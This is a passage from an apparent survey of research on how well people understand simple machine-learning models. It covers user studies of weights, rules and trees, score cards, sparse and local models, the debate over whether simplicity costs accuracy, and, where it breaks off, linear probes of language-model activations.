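Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured a model's size by the number of operations, such as multiplications and comparisons, needed to run it on one case. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models had two, three or five meaningless attributes, named only by letters.

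For the logistic regression, people worked through the sum line by line on a form with boxes for the results, and they could use a calculator. For the network, they filled in a similar form for every unit. After giving the model's answer, they had to say what it would be if one attribute changed slightly. They could see their earlier work but had no boxes for redoing the calculation.

| Model | Right for the original case | Right after the change | Right both times |
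|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

All answers were yes or no, and the experimenters chose the cases so that guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time. If everyone who failed to work out the logistic regression guessed, only about 27% of participants worked it out, even though it was a sum of at most five terms and they had instructions for every step.

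People took longer as the number of operations rose, and a few spent more than half an hour on a network. Their accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for logistic regression, so their results don't show that a hyperplane with five attributes is harder to apply than one with two. They point out that the range of sizes may have been too narrow, and that some participants may not have understood the task at any size, which would hide an effect on those who did. They had planned to include ten attributes but dropped this plan after pilot participants took too long.

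Across all three kinds of model, accuracy was lower where there were more operations. But every network needed more operations than every logistic regression, so the lower accuracy might be due to the extra operations or to something else about networks.

### Four to twelve attributes

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) used models of Boston house prices with up to 12 attributes. The models were additive, meaning that each attribute contributed to the price separately, through either a weight or a curve. In a preliminary study, 305 people each studied one of 27 displays with four, eight or 12 attributes, knowing they would have to answer questions from memory. The displays also differed in how many attributes had curves, and in whether they showed a weight as a bar or as a sloping line in its own graph.

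The researchers fitted a formula to the logarithm of the reading time. If the logarithm is natural, each extra bar made reading take about 5% longer, each extra sloping line about 7% and each extra curve about 14%. Going from four attributes to 12 would therefore make reading take roughly 50% longer with bars and nearly three times as long with curves. The formula explains only about a third of the variation, so individual readers differed a great deal. Longer reading times don't show that people understood less, since a longer list takes longer to read even when every item is clear.

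The main study compared three displays with 398 new participants: a linear model with few attributes, an additive model with a curve for each attribute, and a hybrid. Participants read the linear and hybrid displays faster than the additive one and reproduced them more accurately from memory. They then saw the display again and said how much the price would change if one attribute went from one value to another. Participants with the additive model did best on this task, and those with the linear model did worst.

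This result looks odd, because a weight gives the answer after one subtraction and one multiplication. But with a curve, the reader can find two heights on the graph and subtract them. One participant complained that the multipliers left them "doing a large portion of the math", and another found the negative weights confusing. Abdul and colleagues suspected that the linear model's cruder fit was not the only cause.

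The participants were also selected for their ability to read charts. Only about a fifth of the 1,858 people who started the main study scored the 80% needed to pass a chart-reading test, so the results probably overstate what most people can do with such displays.

### Three weights or six

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms described by six attributes. They explained the network with a linear model, a decision tree or a mixture of the two. The linear model had three or six non-zero weights, and the tree had two or three levels. This difference in complexity had no significant effect on how well people could predict the network's answers or change them by altering an attribute.

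The design could have missed a moderate effect. Each participant saw only one size, and dividing 340 people by kind of explanation, size and subject leaves fewer than 30 in each group. The study also excluded another 300 people who failed questions about the display, and these may have been the people who would have struggled to understand six weights.

Still, the way people used the weights gives reason to expect a small effect. In an earlier session, 24 students thought aloud while using the same kinds of display. Some multiplied and added, but only for the attributes with the largest contributions, and only until they could tell whether the total was positive. Others did no arithmetic. They noted the sign of each weight, checked whether the attribute was high or low, and formed an impression of the total. People who work in these ways would hardly notice three more small weights.

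It also matters whether participants are asked for a class or a price. A participant who ignores half the attributes will often still choose the right one of two classes. If six standardised, uncorrelated attributes have equal weights, the sum of any three gives the same class as the full sum 75% of the time, under the assumptions of the earlier table of shortened sums. For a price, every attribute the participant leaves out changes the answer. This may be why the apartment experiments found a large effect of model size, while Slack and colleagues' tests of logistic regressions and the wine and mushroom study, which asked for one of two classes, did not.

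In *CoAX*, the same research group (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 335 people on models with five attributes and then built a computer model of how these people reasoned. They used it to simulate participants who saw between one and nine attributes. As attributes were added, the simulated participants became less accurate without an explanation, but more accurate with bars that showed how strongly each attribute counted for or against a class. Each bar already includes the multiplication by the weight, so the reader only has to add one more length for each extra attribute. The researchers present these results as hypotheses to test on people.

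### What else changes with the number of attributes

Adding an attribute to a hyperplane also adds a multiplication and an addition, so an experiment that compares two weights with eight changes both the number of attributes and the amount of arithmetic. In other models, the two can vary separately. Slack and colleagues illustrate their method with a tree that has only two attributes, *a* and *b*. One case passes five branching points and takes 17 operations, while another passes ten and takes 32, so the reader's work nearly doubles though the number of attributes stays the same.

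The arithmetic can also get harder even when the number of attributes and steps stays the same. In logistic regression, as in the Titanic nomogram, the same change in the score can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting score. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) reports a survey that compared such models with linearised versions. People who were given the coefficients were slightly better at predicting the direction of a change with the linearised models, and far better at predicting its size. The paper argues that the familiar logistic form may itself be an obstacle to understanding.

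Layout also has an effect, since people took longer to study a weight shown as a sloping line than one shown as a bar. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) examines another source of difficulty, the number of peaks and dips in each curve. An additive model with jagged curves can therefore be much harder to read than one with smooth curves, even if both have the same ten attributes.

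Most of these experiments were also designed to keep participants from using knowledge of the subject. Slack and his co-authors used letters so that nobody could guess the answer, and the 2026 studies used wine chemistry and hid what the classes meant. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it prevents people from grouping familiar attributes into chunks, so experts reading about their own field might manage more attributes than these participants did.

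Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, collect ratings of how well people understand each attribute and look for accurate models that use well-understood attributes. This could favour a longer model, such as one that uses age, weight and blood pressure, over an equally accurate shorter one that uses a single ratio of blood proteins. In a follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg et al. (2026) report some measurable changes in the quality of the explanations and recommend interviews to find out what else needs improving.

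No experiment described here varied the number of attributes while keeping the arithmetic, layout and familiarity constant. An experiment could come closer by comparing a model with eight equal weights to one with eight unequal weights. Both would use the same attributes, but readers of the equal-weight model would only have to add up the attribute values. If people understood that model as easily as one with two unequal weights, the multiplications would be a more likely cause of the difficulty than the number of attributes.

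### Simulation without understanding

Simulation tasks are popular because their answers can be marked right or wrong, and because "evaluable in the head" was half of Feng and Michie's definition of mental fit. But people can pass such a task without learning how the attributes affect the result. In the network experiment, participants used a form that showed which numbers to multiply and add, and 60% gave the right output. When one attribute then changed, only 54% were right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

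The bars in the *CoAX* study made simulation easier still. In its preliminary study, 20 students thought aloud, and everyone who saw bars for and against each class compared the total lengths on the two sides. A person could do this without reading the attribute names. When the bars were missing in the main study, a sum of remembered influences was still the best-fitting strategy in only 32 to 65% of sessions, depending on the data set. In the rest, people seemed to watch only a few attributes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found a few people who looked only at how important each attribute was, without checking whether its value was high or low.

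A person can also understand something useful about a model without being able to simulate it. A buyer may know that the apartment model adds a very large amount to the price for each bathroom, and so distrust its figure for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, without being able to calculate that figure. This buyer would fail a simulation task but pass an error-detection task, which is why Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed both.

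Error detection, too, depends on more than understanding, because people must also look carefully at the case and know enough about the subject to recognise a bad answer. The warning about unusual rooms improved people's corrections without teaching them anything about the weights. Someone who has never bought a home might understand the model perfectly and still fail to notice that its price is wrong.

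Even people who understand every weight may not be able to use them for a larger task. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) makes this point about robots that choose their actions by a weighted sum of features, called a reward function. A human partner might know which of two actions scores higher but be unable to work out the best plan. The paper considers showing only some of the features, or grouping them under more general ones. According to *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), an earlier study found that such grouping struck a good balance between understanding and workload.

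### Preference and performance

Asking people whether they understand a model is easier than testing them, but their answers often do not match their performance. In the first apartment experiment, people given a model with two visible weights rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people given a model with eight hidden weights. They did not follow the predictions more closely, however, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

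Abdul and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Participants took longer over the full set of curves and remembered it less well, but their ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between displays. The average rating was 5.8 out of 7, which may have left little room for a difference to show. Each person also saw only one display, so they had nothing to compare it with. In the logistic regression survey, people could compare the two kinds of model. Most said neither was easy to use, although they did far better with the linearised one on questions about the size of a change.

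*Incremental XAI* (2024) notes in a review of earlier work that people also judge simple explanations to be more probable than ones with more clauses. A short list of weights may therefore appeal to someone who has learned little from it, though the same paper warns that too much simplification can reduce trust. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept a model's recommendations, even when these were wrong.

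Rossberg et al. include an item called "mental fit" in a current questionnaire, asking users whether an explanation allows them to understand the model's logic. This is close to what Feng and Michie meant, but the answers record what users believe about their own understanding. The item therefore has the weakness that Rüping saw in opinion surveys.

If the aim is to find the largest model that people can understand, their performance is better evidence than their preferences. Preferences still matter for some decisions, such as which model a hospital should adopt, because it gains nothing from a model that its doctors could understand but refuse to use.

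### Experts and larger models

The studies with experts provide little evidence about size, because they compare kinds of explanation. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, measured the mental load and performance of 271 prospective physicians given different kinds of explanation. *What is Interpretable?* (2018) had clinicians and machine-learning specialists rate types of evidence about a model, and concluded that linear approximations of complex models may be of limited help in practice. The users' confidence followed no clear pattern.

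In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts discussed what explanations European data protection law requires. Some said plots of each attribute's contribution helped them understand the model, while others called the plots uninformative or "too difficult for me". One said customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation. These comments show that experts in a field may still struggle to read a chart of weights, but they don't show how many weights an expert can handle.

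A 2019 study with 25 people addresses the number of attributes more directly. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Bansal and colleagues concluded from it that removing irrelevant attributes helps users form a correct idea of a model. They also recommended simplifying the decision boundary and making the model's errors less random. The finding about attributes agrees with the apartment results on simulation, but irrelevant attributes are the easiest ones to give up. It doesn't show what happens to understanding when every attribute contributes to the prediction.

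When people can see the weights, the strongest evidence that more attributes harm understanding comes from comparing two attributes with eight. Tests with two to five attributes and with three or six found no clear effect, and tests with four to 12 mainly measured reading time. Any claim about how people understand the 30 attributes of the breast cancer data, or the 256 of the Hopfield network, is extrapolation.

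Most participants could not reliably work out a sum of five terms or fewer from a form, so it is very unlikely that many people could work out a sum of 256 unequal terms in their heads. It is much less certain that people would detect fewer mistakes in such a model, because the number of attributes had no strong effect on error detection even between two and eight. These results are also not enough to calculate how much each additional attribute reduces understanding.

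*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) considers a linear model with 10,000 attributes. Saying that all the attributes add up could describe the model completely, but for most readers this only repeats that it is linear. The paper says such a model might be explainable if its attributes fall into meaningful groups that a reader could study one at a time and then combine. It proposes that anyone who calls a large linear model explainable should have to show how the groups fit together. This is an argument about what counts as an explanation, and it does not say how many groups a person could combine.

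## Rules, scores and local models, and what they cost in accuracy

Readers can apply rules without doing the multiplication and addition that many participants in these experiments got wrong. In the test by Slack and colleagues, people worked out the outputs of decision trees more reliably than those of logistic regressions, but both kinds of model had at most five attributes. With more attributes, the comparison depends on how many rules are needed to describe the class.

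### Shapes that suit rules and shapes that suit weights

Suppose cases are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and a case is positive if x₂ is greater than x₁. The boundary is the square's diagonal, and a hyperplane with weights of −1 and 1 and a threshold of 0 matches it exactly. Ordinary rules, whose boundaries run parallel to the axes, can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

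With k equal steps, each step crosses the diagonal halfway along and leaves a small misclassified triangle at each end. The two short sides of the triangle are 1/(2k) long, so its area is 1/(8k²). The 2k triangles together cover an area of

2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

Reducing the error to 1% therefore takes 25 steps, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 250. One of the 25 rules would be "if x₁ is between 0.40 and 0.44, the case is positive if x₂ is over 0.42". A reader could easily apply this rule and still not notice that the 25 rules together approximate "the case is positive if x₂ is greater than x₁".

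Yes/no attributes can cause the same trouble. A linear model can express "at least five of the nine signs are present" with nine equal weights and a threshold of 4.5. Ordinary rules need one rule for each group of five signs, which makes 126 rules with 630 conditions in total. None of the rules is redundant, because a patient with exactly five signs satisfies only the rule that names those five. The phrase "at least five of the nine" is much shorter, but applying it means adding up equal weights.

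A hyperplane can't represent some patterns that short rules can describe. For example, "A and B, or C and D" takes two short rules, but no hyperplane reproduces it. A and B are enough together, and so are C and D, so each pair's weights must add up to more than the threshold, and all four must add up to more than twice the threshold. But A and C are not enough, and neither are B and D, so the same four weights must also add up to no more than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. Similarly, one rule with four cut-offs can describe positive cases that fill a square in the middle of a plot, but a single flat boundary can't.

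Rules therefore have no general advantage in length. The soybean rules were short because a few signs, such as black internal discoloration, were strong evidence of a particular disease. A sum would have been better suited to a disease with many weak signs.

### User studies of trees, tables and rules

Much of the research on how people read logical models compares one logical form with another. In a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), users considered decision trees more understandable than rules. On at least one of the two data sets, they also considered the more complex models less understandable. These findings are users' opinions and have the weaknesses Rüping described.

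In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had users answer questions from each form. Tables did best for accuracy, speed and confidence, and users also found them the easiest to use. This fits the pancreatitis example, where the table was the quickest way to look up one patient. The advantage can't last as attributes are added, because each yes/no attribute doubles the length of a complete table.

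Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied what makes a set of rules hard to use. They recruited people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them rules about imaginary aliens. Half of the material covered which foods an alien would like in a certain setting, and half covered which drugs would suit its symptoms. Participants had no prior beliefs about these aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

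The first experiment used sets of two, five or ten rules, with two or five terms in each rule's conclusion. Lage and colleagues lengthened the conclusions because people could scan the conditions for the relevant words but had to read a conclusion in full. The second experiment added one, three or five intermediate concepts, such as a group of symptoms, that later rules referred to. Some versions gave each concept a name, and others spelled it out each time. The third experiment varied how often the attributes of the case appeared in the rules, from two to five times.

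With each rule set, participants worked out the recommendation for a case, checked whether a proposed recommendation was consistent with the rules, and decided whether changing one attribute would make a recommendation right or wrong. The experimenters recorded accuracy, time and difficulty ratings. Intermediate concepts had the largest effect, followed by the size of the rule set and then repeated attributes. This order was the same for both subject areas and all three tasks.

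The result for intermediate concepts makes sense because replacing several conditions with one name saves memory only for readers who already know the name well. A concept that a model has just introduced is one more definition to look up. A learning program that shortens its rules by inventing concepts may therefore make them harder to use.

Lage and colleagues built only one rule set by hand for each combination of conditions, so peculiarities of particular sets could have influenced the results. They also tested no sets with more than ten rules. They note that 5,000 rules are much harder to work through than five, which is obviously true, but it remains unknown where between ten and 5,000 rules a set stops being usable.

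Rules are also harder to interpret when they depend on their order. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) in which people described a classifier's boundaries faster and more accurately from independent rules than from a decision list. In the hollyhock list, for example, a reader can't tell which plants the third line covers without checking the first two.

### When longer rules seem more plausible

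A rule can be easy to understand without being believable, like the claim that rhinoceroses can fly. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call a model plausible if people would accept it as an explanation.

Researchers tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible by asking 390 people for nearly 3,000 judgments of learned rules in four subject areas. They found no evidence of a preference for short rules, and in two areas people weakly preferred longer ones.

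Fürnkranz and colleagues link this to known errors in human judgment. In the conjunction fallacy, people rate a detailed description as more probable than a general one that includes it. The rule "foul-smelling mushrooms with brown spores are poisonous" may sound better informed than "foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous", although it covers fewer mushrooms and may be no more accurate.

People also pay too little attention to sample size. Suppose a long rule was right on all 10 training cases it covered, and a short rule was right on 950 of its 1,000. The long rule looks better, at 100% against 95%. A standard correction adds one success and one failure to each rule's record, which gives 92% (11/12) for the long rule and 95% (951/1,002) for the short one. A reader who prefers the long rule may be choosing the one that will do worse on new cases.

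But preferring longer rules isn't always a mistake. The experts who told Bratko that short trees were "unnatural" knew that a diagnosis normally involves other signs. Freitas argued against judging comprehensibility by size alone, partly because size ignores what the conditions mean and partly because users may distrust a model that seems too simple for the problem.

A rule's length may also matter less than whether it agrees with what experts know. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Pazzani and colleagues (2001) found experts more willing to accept rules whose conditions all counted in the expected direction. A rule that treats a normal lipase level as evidence of pancreatitis has a condition that counts in the wrong direction. Pazzani's group changed a learning program so that it ignored attribute values that generally go with a different class.

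An experiment from the early 1990s shows that people can strongly prefer one of two models of the same size. Bernasconi and Gustafson, in *Human and Machine 'Quick Modeling'*, used eight imaginary people described by height, hair colour and eye colour. Three, all with blue eyes, were in the positive class: a short blond, a tall blond and a tall redhead. The tree-learning program ID3 builds a tree that splits on hair colour first. Dark hair means negative, red hair means positive, and for blond hair the class depends on eye colour. Another tree with the same number of tests and branches splits on eye colour first. Brown eyes mean negative, and blue eyes mean positive unless the hair is dark.

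Both trees classify all eight people correctly, but they classify redheads with brown eyes differently. Bernasconi and Gustafson asked 73 people to classify the four remaining combinations of attributes. About two thirds gave the same answers as the second tree, and fewer than 10% gave the same answers as ID3. A simple neural network, in effect a hyperplane, matched the majority in 71% of 9,000 training runs. Bernasconi and Gustafson conjectured that human reasoning is closer to neural networks than to decision trees.

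The results don't justify that conclusion, since the majority's answers fit a decision tree just as well as a hyperplane. The most common answer can be stated as an ordinary rule, "blue eyes and hair that isn't dark". The experiment is better evidence against the way ID3 chooses between trees. ID3 starts with hair because hair settles four of the eight cases and eyes settle only three, but most people apparently didn't want to base a general rule about red hair on a single redhead.

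### Fewer attributes

A sparse model is still a hyperplane but has fewer terms. In the "at least five of nine" example, suppose the nine attributes are independent and each is present in half of all cases. A shortened version uses only some of the attributes and predicts positive if most of those are present.

| Attributes kept | Agreement with the full classifier |
|---|---|
| 9 | 100% |
| 7 | 86% |
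| 5 | 79% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 1 | 64% |

When every attribute carries information that the others lack, removing any one of them reduces accuracy. Real attributes often overlap or contribute nothing, so removing the first few should reduce accuracy less.

Rüping measured how removing attributes affects accuracy on 18 data sets, using four kinds of learning program: a linear support vector machine, one with radial basis functions, a decision tree learner and a rule learner. He started with all the attributes, removed the least useful ones in stages, and estimated the error at each stage by cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used once as the test set. On most data sets, the error rose roughly in a straight line as he removed attributes, then much faster once the number left fell below a threshold. The pattern was similar for all four programs.

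A straight line makes the trade-off predictable, because someone who has seen how much accuracy is lost by dropping five attributes can guess the loss from dropping ten. But the threshold differs between data sets, and finding it takes repeated training runs. Accuracy also depends on how the attributes are chosen. Rüping compared five selection methods for non-linear classifiers, keeping three quarters, half or a quarter of the attributes. The best method was significantly more accurate than another in 39 comparisons, and the worst in only 10. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy in a sparse model may therefore come from keeping the wrong attributes.

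Decision trees showed a different pattern. On all 18 data sets, Rüping could cut branches containing at least half of a tree's nodes without increasing the error, and on several, the smallest tree was the best. On others, the error rose sharply once the tree fell below a certain size. He found no simple formula relating tree size to error. The early cuts did not increase the error because the learning program, although it already pruned its trees, had left them larger than necessary.

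### A score card for the Titanic

Score cards also simplify the weights, by rounding them to small whole numbers. The naive Bayes contributions for the Titanic make a convenient example. Take a man in third class as the starting point. Compared with him, being female adds 2.31 to the log-odds of survival, travelling first class adds 1.60, being a child adds 0.88, and travelling second class adds 0.74. Being a member of the crew instead subtracts only 0.07. Dividing these numbers by 0.8 and rounding gives the card:

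| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Female | 3 |
| First class | 2 |
| Second class | 1 |
| Child | 1 |

The man in third class starts with log-odds of −1.71, so he needs 1.71/0.8, or about 2.1 points, for an even chance. The card therefore predicts survival for anyone with at least three points. It predicts that a boy in first class, who has 2 + 1 = 3 points, survives and that a man in first class, who has two, dies.

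The 2,201 people aboard had 14 combinations of class, age group and sex. The card makes the same prediction as naive Bayes for all 14, so the rounding does not reduce accuracy. The next table compares the card with a simpler rule, a slightly different card and a complete table that predicts the more common outcome for each combination.

| Classifier | People misclassified | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
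| Women and girls survive, men and boys die | 493 | 22.4% |
| Score card | 488 | 22.2% |
| Score card with 2 points for a child | 477 | 21.7% |
| Complete table | 461 | 20.9% |

The second card is better because it correctly predicts that the 11 boys in second class survived. It still can't capture the interaction between sex and class, because it gives fixed points for sex. Most women in first and second class survived, but 89 of the 165 women in third class died. These error rates are measured on the same records used to build the classifiers, which favours the complete table.

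Even so, a rule with one attribute comes within 1.5 percentage points of the most accurate classifier that these three attributes allow. Someone who needs probabilities loses more, because the rule treats women in first class and third class as identical, although about 97% of those in first class survived and 46% of those in third. Comparing classifiers by accuracy alone can therefore make a crude model look almost as good as the best one.

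### Curves instead of weights

Additive models, which add up one curve per attribute, can describe some boundaries that hyperplane weights cannot. For example, the circular region around the Versicolor prototype is where two U-shaped curves add up to less than 1: (length − 4.3)² + (width − 1.3)² < 1. A reader who sees the curves can find the prototype at their lowest points.

Inspecting such models can also reveal mistakes that an accuracy test would miss. Lage and colleagues recount a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which people inspected a classifier for pneumonia patients and found it had learned that asthma goes with a lower risk of death. The association was real, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. It was present in both the training and test data, so using it improved the classifier's measured accuracy. But a hospital that sent these patients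 home as low-risk cases would have deprived them of the treatment that kept them alive.

Abdul and colleagues found that curves take longer to read than weights. Curves also can't represent interactions any better than weights can. A designer can add a small surface for a pair of attributes that interact, but 30 attributes form 435 pairs, so the model stays readable only if few of those pairs matter.

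### A simple model with marked exceptions

Rüping proposed another compromise, in which a simple global model handles most cases and more complex local models handle the exceptions. The user chooses a form for the global model and sets a limit τ, such as 10%, on the share of cases that count as exceptions. A readable description, called a local pattern, marks where the exceptions lie. The local model classifies cases that fall within a local pattern, and the global model classifies the rest.

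People need to read only the global model and the local patterns. They don't have to understand the local models, because they know where those models apply. This is the advantage over training a simple classifier and an accurate one separately, since the two might disagree anywhere.

The possible gain depends on how well the patterns capture the global model's mistakes. If its error rate is ε and the patterns cover a share τ of the cases, with ε at least as large as τ, its error rate on the remaining cases lies between

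(ε − τ)/(1 − τ) and ε/(1 − τ).

If a model has an error rate of 12% and the user sets aside the 10% of cases that the limit allows, the error rate on the remaining cases is between 2.2% and 13.3%. It is 2.2% if every case set aside was a mistake, and 13.3% if the user set aside a tenth of the cases without removing any mistakes.

Sometimes the mistakes do cluster. On insurance data, a radial basis machine was wrong for 60% of the cases within the pattern, which covered about a tenth of all cases, and for only 0.2% of the rest. Such a pattern is useful even without a local model, because people can learn from it when to distrust the classifier. But mistakes clustered significantly in only nine of the 18 data sets for radial basis machines, and in eight for linear ones.

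Rüping then tested the global model, pattern and local model together. He limited the global model and the pattern to so few attributes that accuracy fell significantly, and let the local model use all the attributes. With his first method, the combination was significantly more accurate than the global model on seven of the 18 data sets. Adjusting how readily the program marked a case as an exception raised this to nine. Describing the exceptions by their similarity to typical cases raised it to 12.

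Most of these gains recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With the best method, the error on the insurance data fell from 7.0% to 3.3%, but the full model, which uses all the attributes, had an error of 1.0%. On the physics data, the error fell from 42.4% to 41.4%, compared with 31.7% for the full model. The full model was still significantly more accurate on 14 of the 18 data sets. The gap is partly by design, because limiting the number of exceptions also limits how many mistakes the local model can correct.

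Rüping also applied the idea to 1,885 songs that one listener had sorted into those he liked and those he didn't, using 44 measurements of the sound and 508 word counts from reviews. A global model with a few keywords classified 62.4% of the songs correctly, a model with all the features 67.0%, and the combination about 65%. The keywords included "groove", "smooth" and "jazzy", which give a fair idea of the listener's taste. They also included "paul", because several musicians of that name made music he liked. A reader would recognize the word but learn almost nothing about the music from it.

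The promised limit did not hold in this example, where Rüping allowed exceptions for 5% of the songs but the combination disagreed with the global model on 14.7%. Many songs looked identical when described by a few keywords, so the program could not mark one as an exception without marking the others. Checking how often the simple global model agrees with the combination would show how reliable it is as a summary.

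In a related method, Rüping replaced a curved boundary with up to ten flat ones, each applying near a typical case. This approximation was at least as accurate as the original radial basis machine on 11 of the 18 data sets. On two others it was almost useless, with errors of 45% and 46%, compared with 7% and 12% for the original. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because he reported results for whichever number of flat boundaries worked best on each data set.

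### Explaining one prediction at a time

The simple model can also be limited to a single case. A strict rule for one prediction lists enough of the case's attributes to guarantee the classifier's answer, whatever the values of the others. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) argue that such rules are often too long for people. In their invented example, a rule needs six conditions, including income, debt, citizenship and length of employment, to guarantee that a loan applicant is approved. If the rule names only income and debt, there is a 2% chance that another applicant who meets both conditions gets a different answer.

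Some explanations replace the rule with a short weighted sum that must equal the model's output for the case in question. If the output is an interest rate of 8%, the sum might show that low debt subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11. This tells the applicant that one attribute helped and the other hurt, which a list of the two would not.

To measure how well a sum with k attributes works, Koriche and colleagues create imaginary neighbours of the case by changing each yes/no attribute with probability q. The fidelity error is the average squared difference between the sum and the model on these neighbours, scaled so that a wrong class counts as 1. The applicant cares about a narrower error, which is how much the model's answer changes among neighbours that leave the sum unchanged. Koriche and colleagues prove that this second error is at most the fidelity error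 divided by (1 − q)ᵏ.

The divisor is the chance that a neighbour matches the case on all k attributes. Any such neighbour has the same sum, so the explanation applies to at least that share of the neighbours. Even if all the fidelity error fell on them, their average error would be at most the total divided by their share. With five attributes, q at 5% and a fidelity error of 2%, the bound is 2.6%. Raising q to 50% raises the bound to 64%, which guarantees very little. Short explanations therefore have a useful guarantee near the case, but it weakens quickly for people who differ from the applicant in many ways.

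### Whether simplicity must cost accuracy

Many writers have assumed that readable classifiers must be less accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues reproduce a chart from the US defence research agency DARPA that suggests such a trade-off. They also quote Caruana and colleagues, who worked on the pneumonia classifier, as writing that the trade-off must be made in healthcare. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees. She has collected examples of readable models that are as accurate as the best alternatives, including some where choosing a readable model improved accuracy.

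Dziugaite and colleagues explain how both sides can have good examples. They treat readability as a restriction on the classifiers that a learning program may choose from. The best classifier in a restricted group can't be better than the best in the whole collection, and its error is the *approximation error*. But a program that learns from limited data may not find the best classifier in the group. The extra error is the *estimation error*, which is often smaller in a smaller group.

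For example, suppose the best flexible classifier has an error rate of 5% and the best readable one 8%. With a hundred training cases, the program might learn a flexible classifier whose error rate is 7 points above the best and a readable one 2 points above, so the readable classifier would make fewer errors (10% versus 12%). With a million cases, both gaps might nearly disappear, and the flexible classifier would make fewer errors (about 5% versus 8%).

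In Rüping's results, the restriction often helped. The linear machine had a lower error than the radial basis machine on 11 of the 18 data sets and a higher one on five. On the wine data, the linear machine's error was 1.1% and the radial basis machine's was 22.5%. The linear machine did worse on the ionosphere data, with an error of 13.1% against 6.5%. A simpler boundary isn't necessarily readable, though. The linear machine also had the lower error on the promoter data, but its hyperplane had 228 attributes.

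Rudin argues that many different classifiers are often about equally accurate, and that a large enough collection of them is likely to include a simple one, an argument that doesn't depend on small data sets. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a tool that Semenova and Rudin proposed for identifying when this happens. If one in every 1,000 possible classifiers is nearly as accurate as the best, and simple classifiers are no less likely to be that accurate than others, the chance that none of 5,000 simple classifiers is nearly as accurate as the best is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If only one in a billion is that accurate, the same 5,000 would almost certainly include none.

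The weak point in Rudin's argument is the assumption that simple classifiers do as well as others. The assumption holds for the Titanic data, where even the complete table misclassifies 461 people. Class, age and sex don't determine who lived, so a one-attribute rule is nearly as accurate as a table of 14 combinations. The assumption fails for "at least five of nine", where the attributes fully determine the class and every classifier that drops one makes avoidable mistakes. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where the attributes predict the class imperfectly, as in much of medicine, lending and criminal justice, and weakest where a complicated pattern determines the class almost completely.

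Recent results fit this division. In the 2025 tests by Prasanth and Sharma, logistic regression was about as accurate as their mixture of hyperplanes on the iris data but much less accurate on the interlocking crescents, whose boundary is curved but has little noise. In 2026, Rossberg and colleagues kept accuracy high on two data sets while favouring attributes that people understood. Those attributes already had meanings that people could rate. A single pixel in an image has no such meaning, so a short rule about pixels would be hard to understand even if it were accurate.

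Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a longer formula can be much easier to find than a short, accurate one. A program may therefore return the longer formula even when the short one exists.

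## Hyperplane normals inside neural networks

A neural network processes pixels or words in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, its *activations*, to the next. To test whether a layer's activations capture an idea such as stripes or bad grammar, researchers can train a linear classifier, called a *probe*, on them. A probe is an ordinary hyperplane, but its attributes are activations, which have no names. In the language model Llama 3 8B, each layer has 4,096 activations for every token (a word or part of a word), so a probe's normal has 4,096 unnamed coordinates.

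### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers the phrase "living room". She runs the model on sentences with and without the phrase and records one layer's activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. Each sentence becomes a point with thousands of coordinates and a known class. She uses logistic regression to find weights that separate the classes, then tests them on new sentences. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random sentence with the phrase scores higher than a random one without it, which would be 0.5 if the weights did no better than guessing.

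A high AUC means that a weighted sum can extract the information from the layer, but the network may not use that information.

A reader can learn even less from these weights than from those for the Hopfield network, whose 256 attributes at least had a natural order. There are also often fewer training sentences than coordinates. With 1,000 sentences and 4,096 coordinates, many different hyperplanes can separate the training cases perfectly, and the regularisation determines which one the program returns. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that as the penalty on large weights approaches zero, logistic regression approaches the hyperplane with the widest gap between the classes. Choosing that hyperplane is sensible, but it doesn't make the individual coordinates meaningful.

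### Naming a direction

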